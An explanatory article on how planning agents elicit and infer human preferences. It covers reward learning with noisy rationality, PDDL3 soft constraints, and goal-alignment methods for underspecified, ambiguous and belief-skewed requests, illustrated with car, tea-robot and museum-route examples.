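# Eliciting human preferences for planning agents: underspecified, ambiguous and skewed feedback

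## How agents learn what people want, and why people's feedback falls short

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants so that another person or a machine can act on it. In artificial intelligence, the machine is usually an agent, which is a system that plans and then acts. Examples include a household robot and a program built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text that takes requests in ordinary words). The person the agent serves is the user. Feedback is anything the user supplies about their wishes, whether an instruction, a goal, a demonstration, a comparison of two options, a correction or the answer to a question.

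Agents need feedback because people find it hard to write down in advance everything they want from a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from this difficulty and treats even a written objective as only evidence about the intended one. This evidence is imperfect because people leave out things they care about, use ambiguous words, and act on outdated beliefs. An agent that plans flawlessly from such feedback can still produce a plan that the user would reject.

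### Planning problems and Markov decision processes

Suppose a driverless car has to take its user to a railway station. A state describes the parts of the situation that matter to the task, here the car's position and the time. An action changes the state. For example, driving to the next junction moves the car and takes a few minutes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state (at home, half past eight) to a goal (at the station by nine). Usually, several plans reach the goal. In this town, the car can take either a toll bridge or the free ring road.

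The simplest planning methods assume that the effect of every action is certain. That assumption fails for the bridge, which lifts for ships. The trip over it usually takes 15 minutes, but on one morning in four the bridge is up and the wait adds 20 minutes. The ring road always takes 28 minutes. A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe this kind of problem. It consists of states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. Since it cannot know beforehand whether the bridge will be up, its solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in.

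With a reward of −1 for each minute on the road, the bridge averages −20 (three quarters of 15 plus one quarter of 35) and the ring road −28, so the car takes the bridge. If the reward function also subtracts 60 for arriving after nine, the ring road becomes the better choice. The car leaves at half past eight, so a raised bridge makes it five minutes late. This happens a quarter of the time, which lowers the bridge's average to −20 − 15 = −35, while the ring road stays at −28. The roads are the same in both calculations, so the plan changes only because the description of what the user wants has changed.

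### Preferences as conditions and rewards

Designers usually put preferences into a planning problem as hard conditions, soft conditions or a reward function. A hard condition is one that every acceptable plan must satisfy. A soft condition is one the user wants satisfied but will give up if it takes too many resources or conflicts with something else. A reward function assigns a number to everything that matters, and the planner makes the trade-offs. PDDL3 is the standard example of a language that combines hard and soft conditions. It is a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language, which the organisers of the International Planning Competition use to write the problems that competing programs solve.

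Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added conditions on the whole course of a plan to a planning language whose goals had described only the final state. Operators such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "within" a given time let a designer require that a fragile block never has anything on top of it, or that a truck visits each market no more than once. Any such condition can be hard or soft. For the car, arriving by nine could be a hard goal and "never on a toll road" a soft condition. A plan that breaks a soft condition remains valid, but each violation adds a penalty to a total that the planner minimises. In Gerevini and Long's example, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1, so a plan that breaks the second and third scores 6 and is better than one that breaks the first and third, which scores 11. Since preferences may conflict,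 the planner also has to find the best set that can be satisfied together. *PDDL3.0*, the summary for the IPC-5 competition, describes this as an extra difficulty of planning.

The language is exact, so whoever writes the specification (the goals, conditions or rewards that the planner has to satisfy) must be exact too. Suppose someone wants a group of tourists to see Paris. A single preference about the whole group is violated once if anybody misses the city, however many do, while a separate preference for each tourist is violated once for every person who misses it. The two versions can lead to different plans, but few people who say "the tourists should see Paris" will have decided which one they mean.

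Weights are even harder to set. One competition problem, about trucks that buy goods at markets, has eleven of them, ranging from 1 to 13. To make a condition outrank journey time in every case, its weight must exceed any journey time that could occur, and the writer may not know that figure. Gerevini and Long avoid this problem by adding 1 − 1/time to the violation count. This term stays below 1 however long the plan takes, so time can break a tie but cannot outweigh a violation. The method works, but the writer must already know which condition should come first. PDDL3 planners treat the specification as correct and have no way to account for the chance that it is wrong.

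### Feedback as evidence

Research on reward learning drops that last assumption. The agent starts without knowing the reward function and infers it from what the user does. Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of feedback can be treated as the user picking one option from a set. The agent then translates that option into behaviour whose value it can calculate. Sometimes the user sees the set, as when a screen shows two routes, but more often the agent has to assume which options the user was choosing from. The table applies this scheme to the car.

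| Feedback | What the user does | Assumed options | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks one of two routes on a screen | The two routes | The chosen route |
| Demonstration | Drives to the station herself | Every route she could have driven | The route she drove |
| Correction | Pushes the wheel during the trip | Every push she could have given | The car's route, bent to pass through the new position |
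| Switching off | Stops the car | Stopping it or letting it go on | The route so far, then standing still |
| Instruction | Says what she wants | Everything she could have said | All routes that fit the words, each equally likely |
| Written reward function | Puts numbers on minutes and tolls | Every reward function she could have written | The routes the car would take under those numbers |
| Praise or blame | Answers +1 or −1 | The two answers | The car's route, or the one she expected instead |
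| State of the world | Leaves things arranged in a certain way | Every arrangement she could have left | The past actions that could have led to it |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a similar list that includes numerical ratings and descriptions, in which the user assigns a value to a feature of a state or action. Surveys of agents built on language models use broader categories. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate explicit preferences, which users express directly, from implicit ones, which an agent infers from behaviour. They note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers so often rely on inference.

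No feedback channel is best for every purpose. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want feedback to be natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable by a machine. Sorting answers alphabetically is easy for people and usable by a machine, but uninformative about their values. Open-ended comments are natural and informative, but Conitzer and colleagues judged that the training methods available in 2024 could not use them.

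To learn from any of these channels the agent needs a rule that connects what people choose with what they value. The usual one is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options turns these quantities into probabilities. The coefficient β sets how reliably the better option wins. Take a user who cares only about minutes, for whom the bridge is worth −20 and the ring road −28. At β = 0 she picks at random, and each route has a probability of 50%. At β = 0.25 she takes the bridge 88% of the time, and at β = 1 more than 99.9% of the time. As β grows without limit she never errs. Jeon and colleagues give a reason for the exponential form. Among all the patterns of choice open to a person who settles for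 something within a fixed margin of the best, it is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that margin. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

Many systems set β to 1, or to some other convenient value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared an agent that assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from feedback about reward functions it already knew. Both agents learned from simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands in small grid worlds. When the simulated people were very noisy, the agent that estimated β inferred rewards much better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as an agent given the true value.

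Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If the user absent-mindedly taps a route that is eight minutes worse by her own standards, an agent with β = 0.25 assigns that slip a probability of about 12% under her true reward function. With β = 1 the figure is about 0.03%, so a single slip leads the agent to nearly rule out that reward function. Setting β too low mainly makes the agent cautious, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on that side. They also found that comparisons taught the agent more than demonstrations when people were very noisy (low β), but that demonstrations became the better source as people became more reliable.

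### Underspecified, ambiguous and skewed feedback

Noisy rationality allows for random error, but three other faults in people's feedback need separate treatment. All three can occur in one short request, such as when the user gets into the car and says, "Get me to the station by nine."

Underspecified feedback leaves out something the user cares about, so plans she would reject also satisfy it. For example, a user might ask for a driving route without mentioning that she dislikes paying tolls. A toll bridge and a toll-free ring road both meet her request, so a planner given only that request has no basis for choosing the one she would prefer.

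Ambiguous feedback has two or more reasonable readings that call for different plans. For example, a passenger might ask a self-driving car to take her to "the station" in a town that has a central station and a northern one. Her words could mean either station, and a car that picks the wrong one fails her completely, whether or not its route has tolls.

Skewed feedback comes from false or partial beliefs, and an agent that takes it at face value will go systematically wrong. Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving car to get her to the station at nine because she remembers a train at ten past. The timetable has changed, and that train now leaves at ten to nine. Her request is complete and unambiguous, but if the car follows it exactly, she will miss the train. Unlike a slip of the tongue, this is a mistake she will make again tomorrow.

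What an agent can learn from the request becomes clear from a small calculation. Let it consider two hypotheses about the user. Under "minutes only" she cares about nothing but time. Under "avoids tolls" the toll bothers her as much as 16 extra minutes would. From experience with other passengers the agent starts with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells it to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the observed feedback under that hypothesis, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. A user of either kind is equally likely to say "Get me to the station by nine"; call that chance 0.6. Then

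- minutes only: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- avoids tolls: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

and 0.42 is 70% of the total of 0.60. The agent is exactly where it started. Any other value in place of 0.6 would give the same result, and so would hearing the sentence a hundred times, because feedback moves the agent only when the hypotheses disagree about how likely it is.

The agent can help distinguish between the two hypotheses with a query, a question that takes some of the user's time to answer. The car shows her both routes and asks which she prefers, on a day when a late arrival is no concern. If she cares only about minutes, the bridge is worth −20 and the ring road −28, and with β = 0.25 she picks the ring road with a probability of 12%. If she avoids tolls, the bridge drops to −36 and she picks the ring road with a probability of 88%. She picks the ring road. Multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis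 by the probability of this choice gives 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 and 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264, so the probability that she avoids tolls rises from 30% to about 76%.

The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer when feedback is skewed. Suppose a user cares only about minutes but believes that the bridge is closed for repairs. She drives herself to the station by the ring road five days running, while the car records her demonstrations. Each drive multiplies the odds in favour of "avoids tolls" by 0.88/0.12, or a little over 7. After five drives the agent wrongly puts those odds at more than 9,000 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to a person's actual behaviour improved learning even when that person had systematic biases, largely, it seems, because the agent then places less trust in each piece of feedback. In this example, however, if β were one tenth as large, the agent would still become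 just as sure of the wrong conclusion, after fifty drives instead of five. More feedback makes the mistake worse because the user's errors all point the same way, so they don't cancel out as random errors tend to.

### Why people give such feedback

People leave much unsaid because it seems too obvious to mention. Passengers don't tell drivers to stay off the pavement. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to fix a software bug and misses the requirement that the fixed version still work with older programs. A programmer who takes that requirement for granted may never write it down. People also keep quiet about what seems unavoidable. A user who thinks every road to the station has a toll gains nothing by objecting to tolls.

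Other gaps arise because users do not know what is available. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) studied people's plain-language descriptions of the social media feed they wanted. The descriptions tended to stay within what existing networks do. People named broad topics, forgot to exclude posts that would disturb them, and paid little attention to the qualities that make a post worth reading. The paper connects this with two older findings from psychology. In the planning fallacy, people plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. In the illusion of explanatory depth, they believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step.

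People also lack words for some of their preferences. Someone who likes one-line jokes and wordplay but not political satire may find no closer phrase than "funny posts". A passenger may dislike the way a road bends and dips but have no word for it, and if the car's description of roads does not include bends, she cannot choose it from a menu either. Giving detailed feedback also takes effort. Every extra sentence takes the user time now, for a benefit she may never notice. One participant, asked to write a fuller description of a feed, reported having to think for some time before finding anything to write.

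These explanations assume that people already have a preference and fail to express it. A long line of psychological research casts doubt on that. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them rank the same options differently. In the classic laboratory example of such a preference reversal, people choose the safer of two gambles but set a higher price on the riskier one, although choosing and pricing ought to produce the same ranking. Slovic describes the view that people often construct their preferences during elicitation and do not merely reveal ones they already had. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, trace this to limited mental capacity. Consumers often lack well-defined preferences, so they build them with whatever strategy suits the task. For example, a traveller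 may work out how much a direct flight matters only on seeing what it costs.

The experiment by Popowski and colleagues compares asking people to think harder with showing them specific examples. Four hundred participants each designed a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users supply their own rules for selecting posts. After all of them had described the feed they wanted, the researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group answered questions from an interviewer program built on a language model, which asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, and offered examples along the way. The other group received written advice to consider much the same things and wrote a second description without help. Each participant then rated the top twenty posts from each of two feeds, one built on the first description and one on the second, and said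 which feed they preferred.

After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. After the written advice, the split was 33%, 28% and 37%, which was not reliably different from an even split. The interview also raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Some of the gains came from a single question. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the program asked which region that was. The participant answered north-east Ohio, and the new feed had much more of the local news they wanted. Another had asked for sports scores and got mostly soccer until a question showed that they preferred four American leagues and competitions.

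General advice to be thorough did little, and specific questions with examples did more. This fits the idea that people form preferences by responding to concrete options. But part of the gain may have come from longer, better organised text, because the language model wrote the final description in the interview group, while people in the other group wrote their own. More direct evidence on preference construction is that people who had gone through the interview gave lower ratings even to the feed from their own first description than people in the other group gave to theirs. Since participants were randomly assigned to the groups, the interview itself probably made people more demanding. More detail did not suit everyone. Some complained that the interview's feed had become repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got less about Star Wars than before because the added wishes had diluted the main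 one.

All this fits poorly with the formula P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value), which assumes that choices reflect a fixed value. Conitzer and colleagues point out that preference elicitation often makes the same idealised assumption that everyone has well-defined, consistent preferences and answers according to them, apart from random noise. They are hesitant about correcting for biases, because a designer would need an account of the "true" values behind a bias, and it is unclear whether such values correspond to anything real. A correction might also discard something the person meant. The difficulty is smaller when the error is a mistaken belief about facts, because someone can check the timetable or the bridge.

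### The user's model and the agent's model

When a user has false beliefs, her model of the world differs from the agent's. The agent's model is its description of the states, the actions and their effects, such as two routes, a toll and a bridge that is up one morning in four. The user's model is what she believes about the environment and about what the agent can do. She chooses her feedback based on her model, but the agent normally interprets it using its own.

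The agent's model had the bridge open, so her five drives by the ring road seemed to reveal a dislike of tolls. But she believed the bridge was shut, and in that case a driver who cares only about minutes takes the ring road just as surely as one who avoids tolls, so both hypotheses predict her drives equally well. An agent that knew of her belief would multiply both starting probabilities by the same number and stay at 70% and 30%, as the agent did after "Get me to the station by nine". It would correctly learn nothing about tolls from the drives. Experimenters have also found that mistaken beliefs about an environment change the feedback human participants give.

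Her beliefs about the agent matter in the same way. If she wrongly assumes that the car looks up train times for itself, she has no reason to mention the train, and her request lacks the one fact that would have shown that the time was wrong. Bansal and colleagues warn that users who misjudge an agent's abilities may give it tasks that it cannot do. They borrow the idea of common ground from the study of conversation, where it means the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and know that they share. People maintain it almost without effort through nods and short questions, but when one party is an agent, each side has to check. The agent may misunderstand the user's stated goal, so she needs a way to see how the agent has interpreted it before it does something irreversible.

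Sometimes the car is mistaken and the user is right. She may have heard on the radio that the bridge closed an hour ago, while the car still relies on last night's data. When she takes the wheel and turns towards the ring road, her action is evidence about the roads, but a car that treats its own model as certain will record it as a dislike of tolls.

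## A robot asked for tea: recovering goals the user did not state

A user asks her household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, and a planner whose only goal is "a cup of tea" will use them because that gives the shortest plan. The user wanted good leaves, but she may have forgotten to say so or not realized that the robot could use any others. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how the robot can work out what she wanted from one more piece of feedback, even though that feedback is based on a false belief.

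The user's extra feedback is a plan to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She does not know that this robot cannot climb ladders. Her request is underspecified and her plan is skewed, so neither is safe to follow as it stands. The plan has no outcome in the robot's own model because it fails at the third step, but in the user's model it ends with tea from good leaves.

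### The stated goal, the true goal and the expected state

Mechergui and Sreedharan use classical planning, in which the effect of every action is certain. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and it makes some facts true and others false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and the cost of a plan is the number of actions in it. They chose this simple setting because a lot of earlier work had blamed misunderstandings on the difficulty of writing reward functions. Here the user only has to name some facts, but she can still specify the wrong goal if she misjudges what the robot will do.

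Let G be the facts she states and G* everything she wants. G is misaligned with G* if, in the robot's model, at least one sequence of actions achieves all of G but not all of G*. This holds even if the planner would choose a better sequence. Whether G is misaligned also depends on what is in the kitchen. If she left out only leaf quality, "a cup of tea" is misaligned in a kitchen with some poor leaves but not in one with only good leaves.

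In the human-aware goal alignment problem, the robot must find a plan that achieves G*, if there is one, while asking the user as few questions as possible. It starts with its own model, the user's model, the stated goal and the user's plan. It can ask her whether any particular fact belongs to G*.

The robot can narrow down G* before it asks anything. It simulates the user's plan in the user's model, as if the robot could climb, and notes every fact that is true at the end. Call this set S, the state she expects. If her plan would give her everything she wants in the world as she sees it, then nothing she wants can be missing from S. So

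G ⊆ G* ⊆ S,

where ⊆ means that every fact in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. S is an upper bound on the true goal. It is usually too large, because it also includes by-products of the plan, such as the ladder standing next to the cupboard. But if the robot can achieve all of S by some other route, it has certainly achieved G*, and it never needs to know which facts mattered.

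S also includes facts about things the user never thought about. If a jar of sugar is intact at the start and nothing in her plan breaks it, "the jar is intact" is in S, so the robot will try to keep it intact. To discourage an unwanted change such as a wet floor, the designer has to add the opposite fact, "the floor is dry", to the model. Conditions on the whole course of a plan, like those in PDDL3, can also become facts about the final state.

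When the robot cannot achieve all of S, it has to ask the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect that asking whether a cup of tea is all she wants would fail, because the gap between G and G* comes from her beliefs about the task as well as from forgetfulness. She would never think to say that tea needs water, since she cannot imagine tea without it. But she can easily answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", because she only has to judge the possibility it describes. The interviews about social media feeds showed a similar difference between specific questions and general advice. The robot has an advantage here, because S lists specific things to ask about.

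### What the robot does

The algorithm has five steps.

1. The robot checks that it can achieve G. If it cannot, it reports that no plan exists.
2. It works out S and looks for a plan that achieves all of it. If it finds one, it goes ahead without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it ranks the unstated facts in S by the value of asking about them, and asks about the one at the top.
4. If the user says she wants that fact, the robot adds it to the goal and checks that it can achieve everything confirmed so far. If it cannot, it reports that no plan exists.
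5. If she does not want it, the robot drops the fact and looks for a plan that achieves everything left in S, including the facts it has not asked about. If it finds one, it stops asking and goes ahead. If not, it asks about the next fact.

The robot treats every fact as wanted until the user says otherwise. A poor ranking therefore makes it ask her more questions, but it cannot lead to a plan she would reject as long as the method's assumptions hold. In the worst case, the robot asks about every fact in S, so it always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

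The ranking relies on noisy rationality, with costs from the user's model. Five steps is a long way to get a cup of tea if two would do. A fact that makes all five steps necessary explains why she chose such a long plan, so she probably wants that fact. In symbols,

p(f) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan for G and f|),

where p(f) is the probability that fact f belongs to G*. Suppose the user knows about the poor leaves, so that in her model the shortest way to get tea is to take them and make it, at a cost of 2. Her own plan costs 5. The formula leaves its constant open, so let a fact that explains the plan perfectly have a probability of 50%. With β = 1, the four unstated facts come out as follows.

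| Fact in the expected state | Cheapest plan for tea and this fact | Difference from 5 | Probability | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tea comes from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| The ladder stands by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 18% | 0.5 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.5 |

The last column depends on how far an answer would settle whether the robot can satisfy her:

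value of asking about f = p(f) × V(yes) + (1 − p(f)) × V(no).

V(yes) and V(no) stand for the robot's certainty after each answer. To calculate them exactly, the robot would have to test every combination of facts, so Mechergui and Sreedharan use an approximation. V(yes) is 1 if the robot cannot achieve f, because a yes then proves that the goal is unachievable. Otherwise, V(yes) is the product of the probabilities of the facts that stand in the robot's way. V(no) is the same product with f left out.

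In the kitchen, the only obstacle is climbing the ladder. If the user insists on that, the robot cannot satisfy her. If she doesn't, no obstacle remains (a product of no numbers counts as 1). Asking whether she insists on it therefore has a value of 1. Asking about the leaves, the water or the ladder's position would leave this unsettled, so each of those questions has a value of 0.5.

The robot asks whether she would mind if it did not climb the ladder, and she says she would not. If it has an extending arm that can reach the top shelf, it can now achieve everything else in S, so it stops asking and makes the tea from good leaves. It also carries the ladder to the cupboard needlessly, because it never asked whether it could skip that step. The method minimises the number of questions the user must answer, even when another question would have saved the robot some work.

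By these formulas, the tea example should take one question. In ten runs, however, Mechergui and Sreedharan's program asked an average of 4.2 and a maximum of 8. They do not explain the difference. The program may have used the exponential expression itself as the probability. Climbing the ladder would then have a probability of 1, all the questions would have the same value, and their order would be random. With eight facts to ask about, it would take 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder, which is close to the reported average.

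The table also shows a weakness in the cost formula. Water ranks last, at 2%, although it is the fact the user would least like to do without. Every way of making tea in her model uses water, so wanting water cannot explain why she chose a long plan. A similar problem arises if she has never noticed the poor leaves. Her five steps are then the shortest way she knows to make tea, so every fact in S explains them equally well, and the robot cannot use the costs to infer which facts she cares about. The robot still gets the leaves and the water right, but only because it keeps every fact it has not asked about. The next case takes up the separate problem of wishes that users leave unsaid because they seem unavoidable.

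### Borrowing from goal recognition

The cost formula comes from research on goal recognition, which infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching them act. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe the task as planning in reverse. For each possible goal, their method runs an ordinary planner twice, once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that does not. The smaller the extra cost of including those actions, the better the goal explains what the person did.

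In one example, someone crosses a grid towards one of six destinations, but does not take the shortest path to any of them. An earlier version of the method accepted only shortest paths, so it would have ruled out all six. The newer version ranks them. After six moves, the observed path costs 3.17 more than the best alternative for destination A, but only 0.83 more for destination C. With β = 1, the observed moves have a probability of about 4% if the person is heading for A and 30% if they are heading for C. After eleven moves, only the true destination, E, remains likely.

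Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including computer intrusions and kitchen activities. When the observer saw 30% of the actions and used a planner that finds optimal plans, the true goal ranked first, sometimes tied with others, in at least 93% of the problems of each kind.

Two of their assumptions do not hold in the kitchen. Their observer starts with a list of possible goals, averaging between 2 and 20 depending on the problem, while the robot has to put together the user's goal from separate facts. Their observer also shares the actor's view of the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan handle both differences by scoring the facts in S one at a time and calculating costs in the user's model, so even an impossible plan can be informative.

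They also simplified the formula, which loses some information. In the table, good leaves and climbing the ladder have the same probability, but Ramírez and Geffner's comparison would distinguish them. In the user's model, every plan for tea from good leaves includes all five of her steps, so her plan has a probability of 100% given that goal. If she only wanted tea and a robot that had climbed a ladder, the robot could instead use the poor leaves and then climb, also in five steps, so her plan would have a probability of 50%. Taking the good leaves is therefore evidence that she wants them, which the simpler formula leaves out.

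### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves every such problem quickly.

The proof turns any classical planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot keeps its original model, but the user wrongly believes that it has an action that achieves the whole goal in one step, and her plan is just that action. The robot may ask as many questions as there are facts, so it can find out exactly what she wants, but it still has to solve the original problem to find a plan that works. Goal alignment is therefore at least as hard as classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete.

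Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as a sign that value alignment stays hard even in a very simple setting. But the proof does not show that finding out what the user wants makes the problem harder, because all the difficulty in it comes from planning. The result also concerns the worst case, and modern planners solve many ordinary problems in seconds.

### Tests on planning problems

The main test used 25 problems from past planning competitions, five each from Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Driverlog and Logistics (delivering packages), Elevators (moving passengers), and Rover (collecting samples and images). For each problem, Mechergui and Sreedharan took the original goal as the user's true goal and deleted one random fact from it to get the stated goal. They created the user's model by deleting some preconditions and some effects that make facts false. A program answered the questions.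 They ran each problem ten times and compared the number of questions asked with the number needed to ask about every unstated fact in S.

| Domain | Unstated facts in S | Problems with no questions | Average questions in the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 to 8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21 to 26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
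| Rover | 42 to 69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked no questions. It simulated the user's plan in her model and found a plan that achieved everything she expected, so it never used the cost formula or the ranking. This is the strongest result in the test, because a robot that asked about every fact would have needed between 13 and 69 questions on the same problems.

The robot saved few questions in Blocksworld, asking an average total of 26 out of a possible 29 over the five problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan link this to the small number of facts in these problems. The way they created the user's model may also have contributed. If the user does not know that putting a block down empties the robot's hand, she expects the block to be both on the table and in the hand. No plan can achieve both, so the robot has to ask questions until it can rule one out as a goal.

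The test gives little evidence about whether the ranking helps. If one fact stands in the way, a robot that asks in random order will reach it about halfway through the list on average. In the Driverlog and Rover problems that needed questions, the robot got through 61% and 53% of the list before stopping. In the two Elevators problems, it got through 56% and 28%. Only the 28% looks better than chance, although the comparison is rough because several facts may have been in the way. Mechergui and Sreedharan did not include a run with the questions in random order, which would have shown whether the ranking helps.

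The computing time was short, between about 0.7 and 35 seconds per problem, but the user's time could be a bigger obstacle. In the slowest Rover problem, the user would have to answer 29 questions on average to reveal a single missing fact, and nearly all the answers would be no.

### When the assumptions fail

The robot's guarantee depends on knowing the user's model. If it wrongly thinks she believes the top-shelf leaves are poor, "the tea comes from good leaves" will not be in S, and the robot will neither protect that fact nor ask about it. It could be more careful by simulating her plan in several possible models and combining the results, but it would then have more facts to achieve and probably more questions to ask. The robot's model and the user's would still have to use the same facts. If the robot's description of the kitchen does not include leaf quality, no simulation can add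 it to S. The master's thesis *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui, 2024) lists access to the user's model among the assumptions that future work should relax.

A robot might be able to learn that model from people. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) points out that a designer could reuse a learned model for many tasks, and that groups of people often share the same one. Instead of asking questions, the paper's method uses the user's model to choose a change to the robot's surroundings. In the kitchen, throwing away the poor leaves would make "a cup of tea" a safer request. But this approach depends even more on the model being right, because the user gives no answers that could correct it.

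The method also assumes that, in her own model, her plan would achieve everything she wants. The plan can be longer than necessary, but not incomplete. If she leaves out the step of fetching the good leaves because she thinks it is obvious, S may not contain the fact the robot needs. Writing a full plan also takes effort, and a user willing to describe five steps could probably have added the word "good" to her request. The method makes more sense when a plan is easy to obtain. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that it also works with a plan the user would carry out herself, provided the robot simulates it in her model of her own abilities.

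Wrong answers are more dangerous than a poor ranking. If the user mistakenly says that the robot must climb the ladder, it may report that no plan exists, even though it could have made the tea she wanted. If she mistakenly says that she doesn't mind about the leaves, it may use the poor ones. The algorithm never rechecks an answer. It also treats everything she wants as a hard condition, so a user who prefers good leaves but would accept ordinary ones cannot say so. If she answers yes to good leaves and the house has run out of them, the robot won't make her any tea.

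The test could not reveal any of these problems, because no people took part and the missing facts were random. People are more likely to leave out what seems obvious or unavoidable, and their false beliefs probably follow patterns too. Someone who has only seen robots in films may overestimate everything a household robot can do, rather than forget a few preconditions at random.

### The same problem with language models

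Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave a similar problem to language models. They created 500 problems in five planning domains, removed one to five facts from each goal, and gave the simulated user false beliefs about the starting state. They gave each language model the robot's model, the user's model, the user's plan and the incomplete goal, and asked it for the complete goal but not for a plan to reach it.

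None of the four models tested asked a question unless told to. This is weak evidence about how they would handle an ordinary request, because the prompt told them to name the goal straight away. Their answers were often wrong. Gemma-4-26B named the exact goal in 13% of the Blocksworld problems it completed, and Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the four, reached 52% in the Rovers domain but 12% in Satellite.

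Sikes and Sreedharan then had three of the models write questions for the user. Some were general, such as whether she wanted the robot to move all the packages or only some. Others were based on her plan, such as whether she wanted an image of a certain object, given that the plan included calibrating for it. Another language model, which knew the true goal, answered in place of a user. With these answers, Gemma's score in Blocksworld rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's score in Rovers fell from 52% to 37%. The share of answers that added facts the user did not want also rose, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

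The simulated user sometimes listed the whole goal, which left the model nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as claiming that the goal in the problem file was already complete. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often either happened, so it is unclear how much of the change in the scores came from good questions and how much from the answers. With Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, that false claim would amount to saying no to every unstated fact, and the robot could then use the poor leaves.

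## A trip to the museum: wishes left unsaid because they seemed unavoidable

A tourist asks an agent to plan a route from her hotel to the art museum. She does not know that the city has a metro. As far as she knows, every route crosses the river and goes through the city centre. She is looking forward to both but doesn't ask for them, because she thinks she will get them anyway. The agent's model of the city includes the metro, and the agent sends her that way, so she misses both. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce a method for finding such unstated wishes.

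The tourist's request is underspecified because she has a false belief. The tea-making robot faced a similar problem, but it knew its user's model and she had given it a plan. Here the agent has only a destination and a set of guesses about what the tourist believes.

### Bottleneck states and implicit subgoals

Tulli and colleagues describe the trip as an MDP that gives a reward only for reaching the goal. A bottleneck state is a state that every path from the start to the goal passes through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck state in the user's model that she wants to visit. She may not want to visit every bottleneck state. For example, she might look forward to the city centre but not care about the bridge that leads there.

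The map below adds detail to the example. The agent does not know whether the tourist expects to cross the river by bridge or by ferry, so it considers two user models. In reality, the bridge is closed, the ferry now lands at the museum, and some metro trains stop in the centre while others run straight to the museum. Each cell lists the places she can go to next, and she cannot turn back.

| From | User's model 1 (bridge) | User's model 2 (ferry) | Agent's model |
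|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Bridge | Port | Port or metro |
| Bridge | Centre | Cannot get there | Cannot get there |
| Port | Cannot get there | Centre | Museum |
| Metro | Cannot get there | Cannot get there | Centre or museum |
| Centre | Museum | Museum | Museum |

The centre is a bottleneck in both user models, since every route to the museum goes through it. The agent's model has three routes, and only one of them passes through the centre. An agent that takes the shortest route will skip it.

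States can also be things other than places. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to charge her credit card at the end of the month, but it immediately empties her checking account, which leads to overdraft fees. If she thinks the chatbot can pay only by credit card, charging the card is a bottleneck in her model.

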